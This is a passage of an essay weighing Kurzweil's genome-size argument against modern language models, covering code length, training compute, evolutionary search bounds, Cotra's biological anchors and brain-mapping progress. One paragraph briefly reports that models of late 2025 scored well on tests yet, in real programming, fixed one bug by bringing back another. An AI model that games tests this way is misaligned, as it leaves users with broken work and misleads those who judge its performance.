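Nanochat's 8,304 lines depend on a lot of other people's work. The file listing its outside packages is 2,004 lines long. One of those packages, PyTorch, has more than a million lines, and PyTorch in turn runs on an operating system and processors with 80 billion transistors each. Counting only nanochat's lines leaves out the software and hardware needed to run them. Kurzweil's biological critics accused him of the same mistake, counting the genome but leaving out the cell that decodes it.

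We can use Karpathy's microgpt to estimate how much of that decoder is specific to learning. PyTorch calculates how each of nanochat's parameters affects the loss, and it makes the arithmetic run fast on specialised chips. Microgpt does the first of these in about forty lines of code. The rest of its decoder is Python and an ordinary computer, neither of which is specific to learning.

Leaving out the rest makes training much slower. Training takes roughly six arithmetic operations per parameter for each token. In its one minute of training, microgpt processes about 7,000 tokens, which takes about 180 million operations. The $100 version of nanochat needs 4 × 10^19 operations. That takes four hours with PyTorch and eight modern processors, but would take about 400,000 years at microgpt's speed.

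So the libraries and chips add a great deal of speed but very little information about language. For a computer, the decoder is close to the constant that theorists usually ignore. This reasoning doesn't automatically apply to the genome, because a computer will run any program, whereas an egg seems to work only with the DNA of its own species and close relatives. An egg could therefore contain much more information specific to what it builds.

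### Design outside the core program

Karpathy also lists what separates his 200 lines from a commercial model. Engineers remove duplicates from the training text, filter it for quality and decide how much of each kind to include. They tune the training settings, where a wrong choice can waste millions of dollars of computation. They train the model on selected conversations, then on its own answers, which people, other models or programs have scored. He calls everything beyond the 200 lines "just efficiency" and maintains that none of these steps alters the core algorithm.

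A count of the design can reasonably leave out the chips and the faster arithmetic, but it should include the selected conversations and the scoring. Those contain decisions that someone has to make about how the system should behave, and the core program contains no such decisions.

The scoring has become a large job in itself. Sutskever told Patel in their interview that all the companies have teams that produce reinforcement learning environments, which are tasks that come with a way of grading the result. He suspected that researchers often choose these tasks with published tests in mind. That could explain why the models of late 2025 did so well on tests but, in ordinary programming, fixed one bug by bringing back another.

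Turing saw why rewards could only be part of an education. He wrote that if a teacher communicates only through rewards and punishments, the information that reaches the pupil cannot exceed the number of rewards and punishments given. A pass or fail mark after thousands of steps gives at most one bit, while a single token from a vocabulary of 100,000 can supply up to about 17 bits (log₂ 100,000), and a model predicts trillions of tokens in pre-training. Turing proposed adding "unemotional" channels through which the teacher could give instructions in some language. Pre-training on text does a similar job, and it gives the model enough ability for rewards to build on.

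Companies do not publish enough for an outsider to add up the filters, sample conversations and environments. But the total would have to be enormous for the claim that AI needs trillions of lines to be true. A thousand engineers who each wrote 10,000 lines a year for a decade would produce 100 million.

### What human text supplies

Text, unlike camera footage, records what people noticed, believed and thought worth explaining. Sutskever described pre-training data as "the whole world as projected by people onto text". Those people had brains that grew from human genomes, so a model that learns to predict their writing may acquire some results of human inborn design, such as what people fear or find unfair, although nobody put them in the code. Sutskever thought a model might even pick up something like our emotional value function this way, but he was not sure.

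If so, part of what the genome contributes to a person reaches a language model through its data. The inequality still holds, but the system then depends on human biology more than the small size of its code suggests.

Children also learn from other people, and a child who grew up alone would not discover quantum mechanics. But human populations invented language and writing without any text to learn from. Language models have all been trained on existing text, so their success doesn't show whether a short program could invent language and writing without it.

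Compact learners can acquire difficult skills without copying people. In 2017 DeepMind's program AlphaZero learned chess and Go by playing against itself, with the rules but no record of human play, and beat the strongest existing programs. However, it had a perfect simulation of each game and always received the correct result. The virtual chick experiments also used no human text, but their vision networks learned only to recognise objects.

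The other large difference is the amount of text. At six characters per word, counting the space, nanochat's training data comes to about 30 billion words, some 360 times the most that BabyLM's organisers think a child hears by age 12. Kimi K2's training data is nearly 150,000 times that upper estimate. But by age 18, each of a child's eyes has sent the brain several times more bytes than all of Kimi K2's text contains. Most of that signal is repetitive, but a child could learn a good deal from it about what words refer to.

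But vision is probably not the main reason children need so little language. Turing mentioned Helen Keller, who became deaf and blind before she was two, as proof that education is possible as long as teacher and pupil can communicate in some way. She learned English through touch and went on to write books. Either the brain has a better learning method than language models do, or it starts with more useful inductive biases, or both. Either advantage would have to come from the brain's inborn design, and 62 MB has room for many features that nanochat lacks.

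### How Kurzweil's prediction has fared

Language models support Kurzweil's reply to the software objection. Programs with broad abilities do not need trillions of lines of code, because most of the information they use comes from data. Nanochat has fewer than 10,000 lines, compared with the million Kurzweil proposed, and adding all of PyTorch would still leave the total in the millions. These systems also organise themselves, as Kurzweil told Lanier neural networks could.

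His 25 MB estimate for the brain has no such support. A transformer and a brain run on different decoders and learn from different data, so the code length of one is poor evidence for that of the other. The size of the genome is still better evidence for the brain.

Kurzweil has also been wrong, so far, about how AI would be built. He expected engineers to copy the brain's methods region by region, but the transformer came from Google researchers who were trying to improve machine translation and judged it by how well it translated. Neuroscience had contributed some older ideas, including the artificial neuron and, through Hubel and Wiesel's work on the visual cortex, the convolutional network. But nobody used a map of a brain region to design a language model. In Sutton's account of speech recognition, statistical methods beat methods based on detailed knowledge of how humans produce speech,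 which is also awkward for Kurzweil's plan.

Studying the brain may still help AI. Marblestone wants much better tools for neuroscience because he thinks evolution's loss functions would show engineers how to get more from less data. But Kurzweil expected understanding to come first and the software to follow from it, and Turing's forecast was closer to what happened. Turing wrote that the teacher of a learning machine would often be "very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside", which is still true of the people who train language models.

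## Whether a short program is easy to find

Kurzweil's estimate of a million lines limits the length of the program, but engineers also have to find it. His 25 MB come to 200 million bits, and the number of different files of that length is

2^200,000,000 ≈ 10^60,000,000.

There are far more possible files the size of the human genome than there are atoms in the observable universe, which contains about 10^80. If only one of those files worked, and trying them one by one were the only way to find it, no computer could ever finish the search.

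A commenter on *The Importance of Self-Doubt* (2010), a post on the forum LessWrong, turned this into an objection to Kurzweil's timescale. The commenter wrote that Myers had no argument against the million lines, but that nobody had shown that people could produce the right million lines within twenty years, because the space of million-line programs is so large. Another reader agreed but was a little uneasy, because defenders of intelligent design say much the same about evolution.

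Creationists usually make this argument about proteins. A medium-sized human protein is a chain of about 300 amino acids of 20 kinds, which allows 20^300, or about 10^390, different chains. According to *Mathematical Simplicity May Drive Evolution's Speed* (Cepelewicz, 2018), creationists like to insist that evolution had to hit on the right one. Yet every human cell is full of such proteins, and the number of possible chains shows only that blind guessing would fail to find them.

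The count also assumes that only one program would work. If a share 2^−*k* of all programs would do the job, random guessing takes about 2^*k* tries, however long the programs are. The number *k* can be far smaller than 200 million, because a programmer can rename a variable or reorder two steps without harm. Nobody knows *k* for a brain, but even a modest value makes random guessing impractical. A commenter on *mechanisms too simple for humans to design* illustrated this with Minecraft, a game that generates a landscape from a starting number called a seed. If a useful arrangement takes 100 bits to specify, finding a seed that happens to produce it means trying about 2^100 seeds, which would take 40 trillion years at a billion a second. Growth from a seed can shorten a description, but someone or something still has to find the right seed.

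### Baum on the cost of compactness

Eric Baum, a physicist turned computer scientist, found the small size of the genome discouraging for AI, though Kurzweil had found it encouraging. Baum (2004) argued in *What is Thought?* that a mind can deal with new situations because it runs a compact program that captures the structure of the world, and that this program is mostly in the DNA. He thought evolution had done most of the computing needed to find the program, so human-level AI was much harder than most writers supposed.

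Baum, quoted by Palermo (2020) in *Book Review*, put the program in human DNA at 80 million bits, or 10 MB, and the number of creatures that lived and died in the evolution of humans at very roughly 10^35. If each creature tested one program, they could have tried every program up to about 115 bits long.

Baum then imagined a better method that finds the best program of *n* bits after examining only *n*^4 candidates. It would need about 4 × 10^31 candidates for 80 million bits, a number evolution could have tested, and 6 × 10^34 for the 62 MB of functional DNA, which is still just within his total. But the exponent was pure supposition, and with *n*^5 the functional genome would require 3 × 10^43 candidates, far more than his total. Palermo also doubted that evolution resembles a search for one best program, because it is unclear whether a human or an ant is the fitter organism.

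Evolution does better than guessing because it makes small changes to organisms that already work and keeps the changes that help. *Project to Build Programs that Understand* (Baum, 2008) adds that compact genomes make small changes more productive. A single mutation can give a fly a second pair of wings in place of its balancing organs. If a mutation lengthens a leg bone, the muscles attach to the new bone, nerves grow to the muscles, and blood vessels grow towards cells that lack oxygen. If the genome specified each of these separately, each would need its own matching mutation.

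By then Baum was using a figure of 10^44 creatures, and he called simulating evolution hopeless. He thought writing the program by hand was hopeless too, partly because finding the most compact program that fits the facts is usually NP-hard. A problem is NP-hard if a fast method for solving it would also solve thousands of other problems that have no known fast method. He expected programming each of the mind's many modules to be at least a doctoral project. He proposed instead that people guide an automatic search, since they can say what a mental module is for even though they can't see how it works.

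Baum is right that a compact genome may be the product of a vast search, so its small size doesn't show that it was easy to find. The argument from NP-hardness is weaker because it concerns finding the best solution in the worst case. Finding the best weights for even a three-unit neural network is NP-hard, yet engineers routinely find good weights for networks with billions of parameters. Baum also warned that a system that adds knowledge too freely will merely memorise its examples. Language models do memorise some text, but they handle new questions far better than this warning suggests.

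### How fast selection can add information

Natural selection puts information into a genome by determining which variants survive. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of AI, gave a simple calculation of the rate in *Natural Selection's Speed Limit and Complexity Bound* (2007). If a couple has 16 children and the population stays constant, on average two of them reproduce. Choosing 2 out of 16 is a reduction by a factor of eight, or 3 bits. He estimated that mammals usually gain about 1 bit per generation, shared among all the genes under selection in the species.

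The idea goes back to the geneticist Motoo Kimura, who estimated in 1961 that higher animals had accumulated about 10^8 bits, or 12.5 MB, of genetic information in the 500 million years since the Cambrian period began. In 1995 Robert Worden derived that selection can add at most a small fraction of a bit per generation to any one part of an organism, and he applied this limit to the human mind. Humans and chimpanzees separated perhaps seven million years ago, or 280,000 generations at 25 years each. Even at a full bit per generation, selection could have added only 35 kilobytes (KB) to the human line since then.

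Smith (2006), in *Information content of human intelligence and life*, reached a similar size by a different method. He estimated that describing the network of interactions among human proteins takes either 2.4 or 32 million bits, depending on how he counted. He guessed that 2% of this separates humans from less intelligent animals, which gives 6 KB or 81 KB. Both results depend heavily on that guess.

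These limits now look much too strict. Hledík, Barton and Tkačik (2022), in *Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution*, proved a more general bound:

information gained per generation ≤ *k* *N* *C*, where *C* = Σ *x*_g *w*_g log₂ *w*_g.

*N* is the population size, and *k* is 2 if selection acts on both parents. In the sum, *x*_g is the share of the population with genotype *g*, and *w*_g is the expected number of offspring of animals with that genotype, relative to the average. *C* therefore measures how unequal the animals' chances of reproducing are, and it is zero if those chances are all the same.

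Suppose one animal in 10,000 carries a useful mutation and selection is so harsh that only this animal reproduces. The mutation had a 1 in 10,000 chance of taking over by luck and is now certain to do so, a gain of 13.3 bits (log₂ 10,000). But *C* is also 13.3, so selection has gained one bit per unit of cost. Weak selection is much more efficient and can gain up to *N* bits per unit of cost, because a slight advantage raises the mutation's chance of taking over across many generations and adds little to the cost in each. Kimura and Worden left chance out of their calculations, which amounts to assuming that selection is strong.

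With a population of 10,000 and *C* at 0.03, the bound is 600 bits per generation. At that rate, a million generations could add 6 × 10^8 bits, or 75 MB, which is more than the whole functional genome. Hledík and colleagues think this is unlikely, since some selection was probably strong and changing conditions can reverse earlier gains. Still, the same rate would allow 21 MB since the split from chimpanzees, 600 times the older limit, so a limit on the rate is not enough to show that the human part of the design is tiny.

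Yudkowsky had also argued that selection can protect only about 25 MB of meaningful DNA from mutation, which happens to be Kurzweil's figure for the brain. Hledík and colleagues found that, in theory, populations that mix their genes through sex can maintain far more if the information is spread over many weakly selected places in the genome.

None of these figures measures how much searching it took to produce the genome. If the functional genome holds about 5 × 10^8 bits and 10^35 creatures took part in the search, each creature contributed an average of 5 × 10^−27 bits.

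### Genome size and evolution in Cotra's forecast

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the foundation Open Philanthropy, used both the genome and its evolutionary history to forecast AI. In her draft report, *Forecasting Transformative AI with Biological Anchors*, she estimated how much computation it would take to train an AI system that would affect the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. She gave weight to several biological comparisons, from the computation in one human childhood to the computation in all of evolution.

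For her genome anchor, Cotra assumed a network that does about as much computing per second as a brain but has only as many parameters as the genome has bytes, roughly 750 million. Training adjusts a network's parameters much as evolution adjusted DNA. Because natural selection depends on how an animal fares over its lifetime, she also assumed that the network would get useful feedback only after long stretches of experience, so training it takes a lot of computation. Kurzweil had instead converted bytes of DNA into lines of code for people to write.

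The evolution anchor was her upper estimate. It assumes that engineers with as much computation as evolution used could, at worst, repeat what evolution did. Roughly 10^21 animals might be alive at any time, most of them with nervous systems like a small worm's, which perform perhaps 10^4 operations per second. A billion years is about 3 × 10^16 seconds, so the total is about 10^41 operations. The largest training runs of 2025 used less than 10^27, at least 100 trillion times fewer. The total also leaves out the world each animal interacts with, which Baum had pointed out would take a lot of computation to simulate.

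Cotra gave each of these two anchors only 10% of the weight. She put the median date for transformative AI at about 2050, then revised it in 2022 to about 2040. Yudkowsky argued against the whole approach in 2021, saying that brains and computers use computation so differently that the amount one needs is hardly evidence about the other, and that earlier forecasts of this kind had failed. Cotra's assumptions about progress in algorithms also proved too cautious. She assumed that the computation needed for a given result would halve every two to three years, but researchers at Epoch AI, an institute that tracks AI trends, estimated in 2024 that for language models it had halved about every eight months. Over ten years, halving every eight months cuts the computation needed by a factor of about 33,000, while halving every two and a half years cuts it by a factor of 16.

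The genome anchor has become a poor guide to the size of AI models. Kimi K2 has a trillion parameters, more than 1,300 times the number of bytes in the human genome.

### Observers always find that they evolved

The evolution anchor is an upper limit only if a second run of evolution would probably succeed. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom explained in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (2012) why our own existence is poor evidence that it would. If intelligent life arose on only one suitable planet in 10^20, anyone who wondered about the odds would still live on a planet where it did. Engineers who copied the process might have to repeat it 10^20 times, which would increase the number of operations from 10^41 to 10^61.

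Shulman and Bostrom did not think this refuted the argument. Octopuses and crows solve difficult problems, and their intelligence evolved largely separately from ours. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses was probably a simple worm-like animal that lived more than 500 million years ago. We would exist even if octopuses had never become clever, so their cleverness is some evidence that evolution can get from a simple nervous system to a fairly capable one without extraordinary luck. It can't show that the last step to human intelligence is likely, because only one lineage on Earth has taken it. The origin of life may also have been extremely improbable, but engineers don't need to repeat it to build an AI.

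Philosophers also disagree about how to reason from one's own existence. On one view, a person should favour theories on which more observers exist. More observers would exist if intelligence evolves easily, so accepting this view would largely restore the original argument.

### Gradients, insight and a head start

Engineers can search in ways that evolution could not. An animal's life gives natural selection very little information, only a number of offspring, with no indication of which genes were responsible. Gradient descent computes a correction for every parameter at every step. Nanochat's weights fill 3.8 gigabytes, which allows about 10^9,000,000,000 different settings. The exponent is 150 times the one for Kurzweil's program, yet training took about 33 hours. The size of a search space is therefore a very poor guide to how hard the search is when each step gives a good direction.

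This does not fully answer the LessWrong objection, because gradient descent found only nanochat's weights, and people wrote its code. The code is much shorter than Kurzweil's million lines, but its main ideas took decades to assemble. Researchers popularised the method for calculating gradients in 1986, and the transformer dates from 2017. Still, people did not find these ideas by blind search. They can work out why a design fails and change many parts at once, whereas evolution needs every intermediate form to survive and breed.

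Another reply is that most of the design is much older than humans. Mice have a cortex, a cerebellum and synapses that change with use, and a chimpanzee's genome is nearly the same as ours. If the human additions are small, the step from ape to human may have been easy. Baum attributed most of the difference in intelligence between humans and chimpanzees to language, which lets people pass on what they have worked out.

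But this reply helps only someone who already has the equivalent of an ape's brain. Evolution took hundreds of millions of years to produce that brain, and an engineer who starts from nothing needs a substitute for that process. Language models suggest that the substitute can be quite different from evolution, at least when there is plenty of human writing to learn from.

### Byrnes and the simple core of intelligence

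Byrnes used the size of the genome in his own forecast in *Foom & Doom 1* (2025). He argued that intelligence has a fairly simple core, which the human cortex uses and today's language models lack. He expected someone to discover it, probably within 25 years, and thought AI might then go from unimpressive to far beyond human ability with little further research.

*Is General Intelligence "Compact"?* describes a similar hypothesis, that a single class of algorithms, not assembled from separate specialised ones, works well in every real-world domain. At the other extreme, intelligence would be a large collection of tools, each good at something different. We can't tell from genome size which is right, because either design could fit into 62 MB. If Baum was right that each tool takes at least a doctorate's worth of work to devise, a thousand tools would take at least a thousand times that much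 work.

In the comments on Byrnes's post, one reader doubted that the algorithm was simple enough for anyone to find soon and nearly all at once. The reader raised the familiar objection about the cell and the womb, and also argued that compressed information looks like noise because its repetition has been removed. A megabyte of it is therefore harder to guess than a megabyte of tidy Python code and may contain many more separate ideas.

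The point about compression seems right, and it also applies to Kurzweil's lines of code, since 62 MB of functional DNA could hold many ideas. Byrnes replied that he did not expect anyone to work out the algorithm by reading DNA, and that he used the genome only to set an upper limit on how much there is to understand. He also excluded much of the brain from his claim, such as the parts that specify which muscles to contract to vomit, and he expects people to build superintelligent machines before they understand all such details.

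He told the reader that genome size was not his strongest argument, which is fair, because an algorithm that fits in 62 MB could take one person a year to find or a whole field a century.

### Kurzweil's date

In 2010, Kurzweil predicted that people would understand the brain's basic principles by about 2030. Myers objected that Kurzweil had no measure of progress and might as well have said five years or fifty. Myers added that a penny in the bank also grows exponentially, but it won't be a million dollars when he retires.

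Novella, in *Kurzweil vs Myer on Brain Complexity*, added that "basic functions" was vague enough for Kurzweil to declare victory at any point. He also contrasted genome sequencing with speech recognition. Sequencing the last tenth of the genome was about as hard as sequencing the first, so better machines finished the job ahead of schedule. In speech recognition, each small gain in accuracy was harder than the one before, and he expected the same of the brain. But within a few years neural networks greatly improved speech recognition, and the improvement did not come from a better understanding of how people hear.

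One possible measure is the number of neurons in the largest complete map of an animal's brain or nervous system. Biologists published the map of *C. elegans*, with 302 neurons, in 1986, and the map of an adult fruit fly's brain, with 139,255, in 2024. If the number keeps doubling about every 4.3 years, as it did between those maps, a map of all 86 billion neurons in a human brain would arrive around 2107. Two maps are too few to establish a trend, and automatic tracing is improving quickly, but this record doesn't support a date of 2030. People still had to spend about 33 person-years correcting the computer's errors in the fly map.

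As of 2026, nobody has mapped every connection in any mammal's brain. In 2025 the MICrONS project published a map of a cubic millimetre of mouse visual cortex, with roughly 200,000 cells and 500 million synapses. A human brain has more than a million times that volume.

Brain simulations have grown faster than maps of the brain's wiring. In 2009 the neuroscientist Henry Markram said that a simulated human brain was possible within ten years. The European Union's Human Brain Project, which he helped found, ran from 2013 to 2023, cost about 600 million euros and ended without one. In 2025 a team used the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku to simulate a mouse's entire cortex, with about nine million neurons and 26 billion synapses. No full map of the wiring exists, so the team had to generate much of it from statistics, and the model can't do what a mouse does.

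Researchers have learned more from smaller models. In 2024 Philip Shiu and colleagues gave every neuron in the fly map the same simple rule for firing, and the model correctly predicted many of the neurons involved in feeding and grooming. Some of the best predictions of how neurons in the monkey visual cortex respond have come from networks that engineers trained to recognise photographs. Kurzweil had instead expected engineers to borrow mainly from brain research.

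His plan to model the brain region by region is a stricter test than "basic principles". Researchers have convincing models of parts of the early visual and auditory systems, but much less for the regions involved in planning or language. To finish by 2030, they would have to do most of the work in the next four years.

A complete wiring map of the brain might not be enough either. Biologists have had one for the worm C. elegans for forty years, and they still cannot fully explain how its 302 neurons produce its behaviour.
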